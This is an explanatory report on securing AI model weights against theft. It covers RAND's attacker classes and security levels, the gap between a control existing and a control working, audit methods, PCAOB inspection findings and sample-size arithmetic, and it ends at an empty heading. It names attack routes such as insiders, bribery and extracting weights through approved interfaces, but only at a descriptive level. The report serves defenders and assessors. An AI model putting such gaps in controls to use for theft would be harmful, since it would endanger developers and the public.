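# Whether Security Controls Exist and Whether They Work: What Audits Show About the Protection of AI Model Weights

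## What it means for a security control to exist, to be well designed and to work

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions, so developers protect them with security controls such as locks on the data centre, limits on who may log in, alarms on unusual transfers, and rules about who must agree before anyone makes a copy. Outside auditors examine some of these controls and report on them. An audit report can show a good deal about what a developer has put in place, but it usually shows much less about whether a capable thief would get the weights. Readers can easily assume that it settles both questions.

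Much of the public discussion of the problem uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They concentrated on the weights because these are the product of everything spent on a model's data, computing power and research. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, but running the stolen model still takes computing power, which RAND then priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

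### Why theft cannot be undone

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password, because the thief can run the copied file on their own machines without ever contacting the developer. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that the thief can also remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what.

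Legal remedies are only partly effective. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, noted that the value of take-down requests depends on a model's size and use, since large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A state or a criminal group with its own hardware can ignore such a request. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It based that count on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

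The developer may not learn of the theft. The trade publication SecurityWeek observed that a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave without altering the original file.

All this changes the relative value of different kinds of control. Auditors of company accounts distinguish preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud from happening, from detective controls, which find one that has already happened. The distinction appears in *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing American listed companies' controls over financial reporting. An accountant who finds a false entry in March can correct it before the annual accounts come out, but a developer alerted after all the weights have been copied out only learns of its loss. Detection does help while a transfer is still under way, provided it is fast enough for someone to cut the connection. RAND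 thought the size of leading models made unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

### Four questions about one control

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a security failure. Anyone who wants to know what a particular control contributes to the safety of the weights has four things to find out:

- whether the control exists, meaning that someone has written it down and put it in place at least once (presence);
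- whether it would achieve its purpose if it operated exactly as described (design effectiveness);
- whether it did operate as described, every time it should have, over a stated period (operating effectiveness);
- whether the system withstands a stated class of attacker, whatever controls it has (resistance).

A fictional developer has a policy that two people must approve every copy of its weights. Its staff file 400 copy requests a year to equip new data centres, duplicate models that serve customers, or give research teams a model to work on.

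An auditor can establish that a control is present with little effort, by reading the policy, checking in the copying tool's settings that the two-approval rule is switched on, and asking for one completed request with two names on it. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US federal agencies, treats designing, implementing and operating controls as separate tasks, and presence corresponds roughly to implementing. PCAOB doesn't treat presence separately and classes a missing control as a deficiency in design. Combining the two does little harm in an audit of accounts, where the auditor is inside the company and will notice if a control is missing. The distinction is worth keeping for AI developers, because outsiders mostly see policies, and a policy can describe a rule that no one has yet built into the copying tool.

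Under the PCAOB's test of design, the auditor determines whether the controls would meet the company's objectives if people with the necessary authority and competence operated them as prescribed. Suppose the developer's objective is that no one acting alone, and no intruder with a single stolen account, can take a copy of the weights. Whether the two-approval rule meets this objective depends on whether the person who files a request can also be one of its two approvers, whether the approvers see where the copy is going or only a ticket number, and whether an administrator can create a second account and approve with both, or switch the rule off for an hour. If the administrator can do either, the rule exists but its design does not meet the objective, because one person can still take the weights even if all 400 requests carry two names.

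NIST, the US standards agency, includes the same arrangement in its catalogue of controls under the name dual authorisation, or two-person control. Its guidance, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, presents the control as a way to reduce insider risk and suggests rotating the duty among staff, since two approvers can collude. An auditor judges the design by reading the rule and the list of permissions, questioning the approvers, and following one request from filing to finished copy. PCAOB considers such a walkthrough ordinarily sufficient for evaluating design. One request can be enough because the auditor is examining how the rule works, and the same rule covers the other 399 requests.

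A single request is weak evidence that the control operated all year. The auditor needs the year's records, which should show that each of the 400 requests had two approvals from people entitled to give them, both dated before the copying began. The storage system's log of copies is a useful cross-check, because a copy that nobody requested would not appear in the request records. Suppose the design is sound, but the records show that in 12 cases an engineer made the copy at night and got the second approval the next morning. Each of these cases is a deviation, meaning that the control did not operate as described, and the deviation rate is 3 per cent.

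Whether 3 per cent is acceptable depends on what the control protects. The PCAOB does not require a control to operate without any deviation to be considered effective, because internal control over financial reporting cannot give absolute assurance. This is reasonable for accounts, since a payment that skipped its approval rarely makes a large company's accounts materially wrong, and a company that publishes wrong figures can restate them. But a single unapproved copy of the weights may be the entire loss, and it cannot be corrected afterwards. A reader of an audit report on weight security therefore has more reason than an investor to want to know what each deviation was and which type of report it is. Many technology firms commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant reports on a service company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls at one date,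 while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period.

The absence of known thefts also cannot replace the records as evidence that a control works. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly and does not let them infer that it is effective from the absence of errors in the accounts. This reasoning applies even more strongly to weights, because a thief can copy them without leaving visible damage.

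Even if the year's records are perfect, with 400 requests, 800 valid approvals and no unrequested copies, the developer still does not know whether it would withstand a determined criminal group. The approval rule covers only people who ask for a copy. It does not stop an intruder who finds a forgotten backup on a research server or takes over the machines that run the model for customers. It also fails if both approvers are in on the theft. PCAOB lists collusion and improper override by management among the inherent limits of internal control, and Graduate School USA's *Importance of Internal Controls for Auditors*, a teaching text on the federal rulebook, states that no internal control can guarantee its objectives, however well an organisation designs, implements and operates it.

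Presence, design effectiveness and operating effectiveness are properties of a control, and the developer's own documents can provide much of the evidence for them. Resistance depends on the whole system and the particular attacker, so evidence for it has to start from a description of that attacker and cover the routes open to them, including any where the developer has placed no control. This evidence comes partly from analysis of the system and partly from skilled people trying to break in.

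A bad answer to one question does not imply a bad answer to the next, either. The developer with 12 late approvals may still have been safe that year. Another developer might have no approval rule and yet be harder to steal from, because its weights sit on a server that can send out very little data. RAND describes such an arrangement, in which researchers may run any code on the weights but the total output stays below, for instance, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. An auditor whose checklist required two approvals would mark the second developer down.

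### Five classes of attacker and 38 ways in

Resistance can only be described relative to who is attacking. RAND therefore defined a scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each a class of attack operation with a rough ceiling on people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about protecting research know-how, kept the same definitions.

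| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
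| OC4 | Leading state institutions, standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers' budget grows a millionfold from the top of the table to the bottom. OC3 is unusual because it combines a gang of ten outside hackers with a disgruntled senior researcher who can reach the systems without any hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap.

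Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, one at SL2 most professional opportunists, one at SL3 criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND uses weaker wording for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet build such a system.

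Between the attackers and the defences stands a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They are:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing the main security system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI;
- non-trivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping;
- physical access;
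- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

RAND included an attack vector in its catalogue if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that never became public. The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic protection. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

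The fictional developer's approval rule looks narrow against this catalogue. It hinders a single bribed employee, or an intruder who tries to order a copy with one employee's stolen login. It does little about a flaw in the software that serves the model, a compromised supplier, or someone who carries a storage device out of the building. Within the category of bypassing the main security system, RAND lists additional, less secure copies of the data as a separate vector, and notes that a thief can use such a copy even where security is otherwise comprehensive. Vectors from different categories are often independent paths to the weights, so spending more on defending against one does not make up for neglecting another.

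### A level and its list of measures

RAND defines each level by an outcome. At SL3, for example, the system can likely thwart syndicates and insiders. For each level RAND also published a benchmark, a list of the concrete measures that it estimated, after consulting its experts, to be the minimum for a system with that outcome. Because the definition and the benchmark share a label, a developer that says it is "at SL3" could mean either. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Nevo, the study's lead author, separates the thresholds from the benchmarks for achieving them. It treats SL2 as an outcome, protection against professional opportunists but not against syndicates or insiders.

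RAND used the attack scores to place each security measure in the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the vector it protects against. The researchers then adjusted the lists over several rounds of expert comment, looking for reasonable compromises where the comments conflicted. The SL3 list restricts copying more than the fictional developer's rule does. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve copying. Each approval covers a predetermined number of copies, and no more than 20 people are able to make them. The list also includes everything in SL1 and SL2 and adds, among many other measures, a small number of central storage locations, software interfaces that keep even authorised researchers from reading the weights directly, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security, and attack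 exercises by an elite outside team.

RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform security teams' decisions and not to supersede them. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the same caution about their own lists. The caution is warranted because a developer could tick every item on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to an OC3 attacker.

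A tick on a checklist may show only that a control exists. RAND advises organisations to have "mature and effective versions" of the controls at one level before they invest in the next, but a completed checklist does not show whether a control is mature or was installed last week. Several entries also depend on judgement. The SL3 list allows researchers to work with the weights through interfaces that the developer's own security team has certified as difficult to abuse. RAND gives an example of how this certification could go wrong. A reviewer looking for code that copies the model might approve code that returns a single weight on request, but an insider who runs that code often enough can extract all the weights.

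The list is also an estimate, and the experts behind it did not fully agree. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less, or would have added or removed a few measures. They disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a developer cut that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. One view was that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and another was that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL3 list is therefore a compromise, and some of the experts would want a developer that completes it to do more.

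RAND also assumed that attackers, particularly the most capable ones, have methods that security experts don't yet know about. Known methods are getting cheaper as well. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* revisited a set of hacking exercises that human participants had mostly struggled with, even with AI assistance. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, solved each exercise in under an hour with little guidance, at a total cost below $20. These were self-contained puzzles, and a defended company network is a much harder target, so the result does not show that an amateur can now do what a syndicate could do in 2024. But it does weaken the link between an attacker's budget and skill. The attacker classes depend on that link, and the assignment of security measures to levels depends on the classes.

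RAND considered the case against publishing lists. General security frameworks, including NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework, had been moving away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That makes it easier to fit security to circumstances, but in RAND's view it also means that organisations can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough against the same attacker. This may be fine or even useful where a company bears its own losses. However, the theft of a dangerous model could harm people who had no part in deciding how to protect it. To discuss security with a developer, policymakers also need some common measure of how its precautions translate into actual security.

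The researchers acknowledged that both approaches can fail. An organisation can follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure because the framework contains nothing concrete, while a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs. RAND leaned towards the prescriptive approach and suggested using the result to identify developers whose security consistently falls short of what experts would expect at a given level, as opposed to those that reach the same goals by slightly different means. By that standard, the fictional developer, which has two approvers and no executive among them, has a gap to explain. It might have a good explanation, such as a strict limit on how much data can leave the servers, but an assessor would then have to examine that limit with the same four questions.

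## How auditors test whether a control worked over a period

An auditor follows a fairly standard sequence to find out whether the fictional developer's two-approval rule worked all year. The auditor obtains a description of the control, follows one copy request through it, evaluates the design, decides which requests and months to cover, tests cases, assesses anything that went wrong and writes an opinion.

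Three American rulebooks contain versions of this sequence. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues the criteria and guidance for SOC 2 reports. The PCAOB's AS 2201 concerns financial reporting but is unusually explicit about what counts as evidence that a control works. SP 800-53A, which NIST (2022) publishes alongside its catalogue of controls, comes from security rather than accounting. NIST intends its procedures to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired security outcomes.

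### From the description to the list of cases

In a SOC 2 examination, the audited company's management first describes the system and its controls and signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls are effective. The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and the company chooses which of them the report will cover. The criteria are mostly aims, such as limiting access to authorised people, and the company decides which controls will meet them.

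The developer writes the description of the control that the auditor will test. If the description is "Two authorised employees approve every copy of the weights before copying begins", a single late approval contradicts it. "Copies of the weights require appropriate approval" would still be true if one junior manager had approved every request. An auditor can object that the vaguer control is too weak to meet the criteria, but if the auditor accepts it, later tests can only show that the developer followed a weak control.

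The auditor then follows one request through the process. The PCAOB expects the auditor to use the same documents and software as the company's own staff, and to ask questions that go beyond the single case. These questions can matter more than the case itself, because a request filed during working hours will probably show no problems. Asking the engineer what happens at two in the morning, when the second approver is asleep, may reveal a habit of copying first and getting approval later.

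The PCAOB tells auditors to concentrate on the areas of highest risk and lets them skip redundant controls, "unless redundancy is itself a control objective". Redundancy is often an objective in protecting model weights. RAND's SL3 list, for example, calls for two independent layers. If an auditor finds the first layer sound and leaves the second untested, that is acceptable by the standards of a financial audit, but it does not establish that the weights have two independent layers.

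To test whether a control operated, the auditor needs the population, meaning all the occasions on which the control should have operated. Here that is the year's 400 requests. The list usually comes from the developer's own ticketing system, so the auditor has to check that it is complete. If the list leaves out requests marked "urgent", no sample drawn from it will contain one. The same problem can arise when the control itself relies on a list. For example, an executive who reviews a monthly list of people with access to the weights can't question names that were left off it.

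The period matters as much as the population. SOC 2 Type 2 reports usually cover three to twelve months. An opinion under AS 2201 applies to a single date, the end of the company's financial year, although the auditor must see the controls operate for long enough before it. If a company replaces a weak control in September and the new one has run long enough to test by December, the auditor can give an opinion on the company's controls without testing the old one. That works reasonably well for accounts, because the auditor also checks the year's figures directly, but it would be a poor rule for weights, because a thief who copied them in March still has them in December. A Type 2 opinion fits the risk of theft better because it covers its whole stated period, provided that each report starts where the previous one stopped.

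### Asking, watching, reading and redoing

PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Applied to the two-approval rule, they would look like this:

| Kind of test | What the auditor does | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
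|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks engineers and approvers how they handle requests | Misunderstandings, and habits that staff are willing to mention | Anything staff do not know or would rather not discuss |
| Observation | Watches staff handle a few requests | Whether approvers look at the destination or simply click | What they do at night or when nobody is watching |
| Inspection | Reads requests, approval times and copy logs | The 12 approvals that came after the copy | Approvals given without thought; copies that left no record |
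| Re-performance | Checks each approver against the list of authorised people; files a request with one approval to see whether the tool refuses it | Approvers who had lost their authority; a tool that accepts one person twice | Routes that do not pass through the tool; two approvers acting together |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The PCAOB's inspectors, who review the work of firms that audit listed companies, still find auditors relying on inquiry alone. In one audit described in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), KPMG did nothing beyond asking to determine whether a company's process for controlling software changes covered certain reports.

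A subtler weakness of inspecting records is that an approval record shows only that someone approved. In three of the eight KPMG audits that the inspectors found deficient, the firm had tested a review or approval without evaluating what the reviewers did. One of these controls governed access to recovery information that a financial company kept in case it lost the devices holding its passwords. KPMG had not looked at how the reviewers decided that the access, including its duration, was reasonable. An auditor of the two-approval rule would similarly need to ask whether the approvers compare the destination with a list of known data centres, and whether they have ever refused a request. If they approved 800 requests in a year and refused none, every request may have been proper, or the approvers may not have read them.

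NIST divides assessment into three methods, which are examining (reading, inspecting or observing), interviewing people, and testing, which means exercising a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. Testing suits security particularly well because assessors can create a revealing case instead of waiting for one to turn up in the records. If a control requires two people to approve a request, for example, they can file a request with a single approval, one with two approvals from the same person's two accounts, and one with an approval from somebody who left the team last month.

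SP 800-53A also separates depth, which is how rigorously the assessor examines each item, from coverage, which is how many items and types of items the assessor examines. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. For basic coverage, NIST asks for a representative sample. A test of basic depth tries the copying tool only from the outside, while a comprehensive one uses detailed knowledge of how the tool works inside. One assessor could count the names on all 400 requests and never open the tool, while another could study the tool's code line by line at one site and ignore the other six. Both could truthfully report having tested the control, so the developer's customers would need to know the depth and coverage to tell the two tests apart.

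The PCAOB asks auditors for more evidence as the likelihood and consequences of a control's failure increase. It notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. It also tells them to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. The number of the 400 requests that an auditor should examine depends on separate sampling calculations.

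### Controls that run by themselves

If the developer's copying tool will not start a copy until it has recorded two approvals, an auditor might test the two-approval rule only once. They would file a request with one approval, check that the tool refuses it, then add a second approval and check that the copy begins. This one test can stand in for the year's cases if the software has not changed, because unchanged software handles each request the same way, whereas people forget, hurry and do favours for colleagues.

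The argument holds only if the control has not changed. The PCAOB lets an auditor carry forward an earlier test of a fully automated control, a practice it calls benchmarking, if the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them. The auditor must also verify that the control itself has not changed since the earlier test. Benchmarking works best with purchased software whose vendor does not let customers change the code. It is much less suited to a copying tool that the developer's own engineers rewrite every few weeks.

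The program can also stay the same while the data it relies on changes. The PCAOB cites an automated interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. The copying tool depends on the list of authorised approvers and on a setting that tells it which files count as weights. If an administrator adds 50 names to the list, the control becomes much weaker. Changes elsewhere in the business can also weaken a control. A rule that applies to any file above a certain size would stop working if the developer began storing its models in many small pieces.

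Weights make this harder because they can be copied during a brief lapse in the control. An administrator could switch off the approval rule for an hour in July, copy the weights and switch the rule back on. An auditor who tested the tool in March and confirmed in December that it was running the same version with the same settings would not detect this. The auditor needs a complete change log that the administrator could not edit, and has to test the control over changes as carefully as the approval rule.

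The PCAOB's inspection of KPMG found weaknesses both in its tests of automated controls and in its tests of controls over system changes. At an industrial company, KPMG tested an automated control over purchases that relied on data in a computer system. It also tested the company's control over changes to that system, but did not evaluate how the person reviewing changes established that each one had been properly tested and approved. The PCAOB concluded that this weakness also made the test of the purchasing control insufficient. At a communications company, KPMG tested automated controls over the transfer of customer data without testing their configuration or programming, or doing anything else that would show they worked.

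### Controls that had no occasion to run

Some controls rarely need to operate. For example, the developer might have a procedure for cutting its outside connections within two minutes of an alarm that someone is copying the weights out. If no alarm sounded during the year, there are no cases to test. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the accountant should then explain that the circumstances did not arise and that they therefore did not test whether the control operated, though they can still judge its design.

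An audit can therefore produce a clean report without testing the controls that would matter most during a theft. A developer can fill part of the gap with a drill, but a drill that everyone expects at ten in the morning is weak evidence of how staff would respond on a Sunday night. Under NIST's test method, the assessor can also trigger the alarm and time the response.

The occasion to use a control may also come only after the audit period ends. The financial company with the recovery information held certain assets for customers, and its staff needed passwords stored on mobile devices to reach them. The company carried out transactions in these assets only after year-end, and KPMG tested the control over starting and approving them at that point. The PCAOB found this insufficient because KPMG had not checked that the company had access to the devices and passwords at year-end, or that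 the control had not changed since then. KPMG had also not identified or tested any control against misuse or loss of the devices. Although this was a financial audit, the missing evidence concerned keys, devices and who could use them, which an auditor of weight security would also have to examine.

### From deviations to an opinion

The fictional developer's records contain 12 late approvals. Under AS 2201, the auditor has to consider how these deviations affect the risk associated with the control, the amount of further evidence needed and the conclusion about whether the control operated effectively. The cause of the deviations matters more than their number. If the tool is meant to block a copy until the second approval arrives, the 12 late approvals show that it does not, and the auditor should re-examine the design. If one engineer on the night shift had special permission to start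 copies before the second approval, the auditor has to find out who else has that permission.

The fact that all 12 copies turned out to be legitimate should not reassure an auditor. The PCAOB bases the severity of a deficiency on whether there is a reasonable possibility of a misstatement and how large it could be, not on whether one occurred. By the same reasoning, the habit of late approval matters because someone could have used it to take a copy of the weights.

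A control that ran only partly can also be a deviation. At a bank in the KPMG inspection, an internal team reviewed loan ratings every year under a plan that covered particular lending units. The team had not finished all the planned units, and KPMG did not take this into account when it tested the control. A developer's yearly review of who can reach the weights could fail in the same way if staff completed it for only five of seven storage sites.

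In both Type 1 and Type 2 reports, the auditor gives an opinion on whether management's description is fair, including whether the developer has actually put the controls in place, and on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 1 report gives these opinions as of a single date, so it shows roughly that the developer had a sensible rule in place on, for instance, 30 June. A Type 2 report gives them for the whole period and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked, with a list of the tests and their results. Because of this difference, the PCAOB does not let a company's financial auditor treat a supplier's report without tests of controls as evidence that the supplier's controls work.

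An accountant who finds serious problems can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. Otherwise the opinion is clean, even if the results list deviations such as the 12 late approvals. Anyone relying on the report therefore has to read the results as well. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who have a reason to see them, so most outsiders learn only that the developer has a report.

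### What a clean Type 2 opinion covers

In a clean Type 2 opinion, an accountant states that the described controls operated effectively over a stated period. "Effectively" means that the controls gave reasonable assurance, under the chosen criteria, that the company met its commitments to customers and its own requirements for the system. Each part of the opinion limits what a reader can infer about the protection of model weights.

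Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The controls give reasonable assurance that the company meets its commitments, and the accountant's work gives reasonable assurance that the controls provide that assurance. These commitments are usually promises to customers about their data and the availability of the service. A developer could keep them even if its weights were stolen, and the people a stolen model could harm are not party to the contract. The developer also sets the scope of the audit, which may not include the weights.

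The opinion may also depend on what the supplier's customers do. The PCAOB warns that a supplier's controls may achieve their objectives only if its customer applies certain controls of its own, and requires the customer's auditor to check that it does. A cloud company's clean report could hold only if the AI developer renting its machines properly decides who may log in. If the developer cites that report as evidence that its weights are safe, someone still has to examine the developer's own controls.

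The opinion also does not extend beyond the period. The PCAOB requires auditors to warn that controls may become inadequate as conditions change or as people stop following them. When significant time has passed since a supplier's report, an auditor relying on it has to ask what has changed and may need to do more work. A report covering a period that ends in June is therefore weak evidence about the protection of a model that finished training in November.

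A clean opinion also does not establish that nothing was wrong. AS 2201 does not require an auditor to look for every lesser deficiency, and the auditor should not report that there were none. Inspectors who reviewed KPMG's work found that in five of 61 audits the firm had nevertheless told the client's audit committee that it had identified no significant deficiencies, and in another that it had identified no control deficiencies. Developers could presumably also overstate in their marketing what an audit established.

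The opinion also contains no statement about attackers. The accountant does not need to specify whether the thief is an amateur, a syndicate or a state, or estimate what any of them could do. Some auditors read the results of attack exercises as part of their evidence, but they use them to judge whether the developer carried out the "penetration testing" control.

### How often auditors fall short

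All of this assumes that the auditor does the work properly. The best public evidence of whether auditors do comes from the PCAOB, which inspects the six largest American audit firms every year. Its most serious finding is that a firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reported that inspectors made this finding in 8 per cent of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. The rates at the two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34 and 33 per cent.

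These figures include every kind of audit failing. The PCAOB separately counts audits in which a firm did not sufficiently do the work described above, which is testing the design or operation of the controls it had selected. The counts appear in the KPMG report and in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C* (2026). The table compares them with the number of inspected audits that included an opinion on controls.

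| Firm | Unsupported opinions of any kind, 2025 | Insufficient tests of chosen controls, 2025 | Insufficient tests of chosen controls, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 8 of 64 | 4 of 56 | 8 of 58 |
| Ernst & Young | 3 of 64 | 2 of 59 | 13 of 59 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 6 of 64 | 2 of 55 | 4 of 54 |
| Grant Thornton | 9 of 27 | 3 of 23 | 5 of 19 |
| BDO | 10 of 29 | 2 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| All five | 36 of 248 | 13 of 211 (6%) | 36 of 208 (17%) |

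The sixth firm had three unsupported opinions in 64 audits. Its report, PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), gives no count for the failing described above, but it does give a count for a more basic failing, in which the auditor neither identified nor tested any control against an important risk. Across all six firms, inspectors found this more basic failing in 13 of 268 audits in 2025 and 23 of 258 in 2024.

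In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, questioned the 2025 drop. Kramer calculated that earlier trends would have put the Big Four's overall rate at 14 to 17 per cent, not 8. Kramer thought better audits were unlikely to explain the whole difference and suspected that a more lenient board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission above it, had removed some findings, but acknowledged that this was speculation about a confidential process. Ernst & Young, whose overall rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a year, credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The public record doesn't show how much of the drop reflects better audits, so it seems safer to treat the 2024 and 2025 figures as a range than to rely on the lower one.

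The inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, and the PCAOB cautions that its selection is not representative. Across the six reports, 36 of the 234 audits chosen for risk in 2025 had unsupported opinions (15 per cent), against 3 of the 78 chosen at random or for a special topic (4 per cent). The typical audit of a large company is therefore probably better than the headline rates suggest. But inspectors review only part of each audit and could have missed failings in the rest.

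An unsupported opinion can still be correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, stresses that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Only one company, a BDO client, restated its accounts in connection with the 2025 inspections of 312 audits. This is less reassuring for security than for accounts, because an auditor of accounts who tests a control badly still has to check the figures directly, for example by counting stock or confirming a debt with the debtor, and may catch the error that way. A SOC 2 auditor has no equivalent figures to check. If they test the two-approval rule poorly, the rest of the examination may not reveal that a copy of the weights was made without both approvals, or that a thief has a copy.

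The inspection figures therefore apply only partly to security audits. They show that large, experienced firms sometimes fail to gather enough evidence that a control works, even when they follow a detailed standard and expect an inspection. These firms fail on tasks that security auditors also perform, such as testing change control and finding out what approvers check. The figures do not give an error rate for SOC 2 work, which the PCAOB does not inspect, and accounting firms' reviews of one another produce no comparable public count of failed control tests. Security auditors may know computer systems better than the accountants in these inspections do, but no public inspector checks their work, and some have issued reports on tests they never performed.

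The differences between firms are at least a practical reason to check who signed a report. Across all the firms it inspected, PCAOB found unsupported opinions in 39 per cent of audits in 2024, about twice the Big Four's rate. AS 2201 requires an auditor who relies on a supplier's report to inquire into the competence, reputation and independence of whoever signed it. A government or customer relying on an AI developer's Type 2 report has the same reason to make those inquiries.

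## What an audit sample can and cannot reveal

Suppose the auditor reads 25 of the fictional developer's 400 copy requests and finds two valid, timely approvals on every one. That is some evidence about the other 375, and the auditor can calculate how strong it is using attribute sampling. They mark each selected request as a deviation or not, then use the count to draw a conclusion about the rate of deviations among all 400.

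### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Before selecting any requests, the auditor chooses two numbers. One is the tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate they would accept without changing their planned assessment of the control. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, gives example rates of 5 per cent or less for an auditor who wants to rely heavily on the sample, and 10 per cent or more for one who has other tests to draw on.

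The other number is the confidence level. At 95 per cent confidence, a control whose true deviation rate equals the tolerable rate should pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. A control that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the control was to be good before the test.

Each sample size comes with a maximum number of deviations, and the auditor accepts the control if the sample contains no more than that. The simplest plan allows none. If the true deviation rate is p, a randomly chosen request has no deviation with probability 1 − p. In a large population, n randomly chosen requests all have none with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this probability to be at most 1 − confidence, and solving for n gives the smallest sample that is large enough:

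n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a tolerable rate of 10 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, the required sample size is ln(0.10) / ln(0.90) = 21.9, so the auditor needs 22 items. For 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, it is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, or 59 items. For 1 per cent at the same confidence, it is 298.1, or 299 items.

| Tolerable deviation rate | Items needed at 90% confidence | Items needed at 95% confidence |
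|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

For low tolerable deviation rates, the sample size needed for 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the rate, provided the auditor finds no deviations in the sample. Halving the tolerable rate therefore roughly doubles the number of items to test.

Audit guidance gives similar figures. For a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, the PCAOB gives the example of a sample of 60 with no deviations, and warns that two or more may be too many. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992) lists 59. In GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of US federal agencies, the standard sample for testing controls is 45 with no deviations, or 78 if the auditor allows one. HUD, the US housing department, rounds up to minimum samples of 25 or 50 at 90 per cent confidence. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*,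 Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six large audit firms. The firms' answers implied samples of between 22 and 59, and they typically planned for no deviations.

Very low tolerable rates rarely appear in this guidance. The housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG 2011) considered a rate of 5 to 10 per cent acceptable. The AICPA's 2017 planning tables start at 2 per cent, as reproduced in *Benchmark against Appendix A (AICPA 2017)* (Derks 2024), which uses them to test audit software. The older AICPA guide lists samples of 234 and 361 items, but says that these are only illustrations and that testing a control on that scale may not be worth the cost. An auditor who tested 299 items to support a rate below 1 per cent would need a sample of similar size.

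GAO considers 90 per cent confidence enough for testing controls because the auditor generally gets further assurance from other work, such as walkthroughs and direct checks of the figures. A SOC 2 auditor has no figures to check, so this reason for accepting a smaller sample is weaker in a security audit.

### Twenty-five requests out of 400

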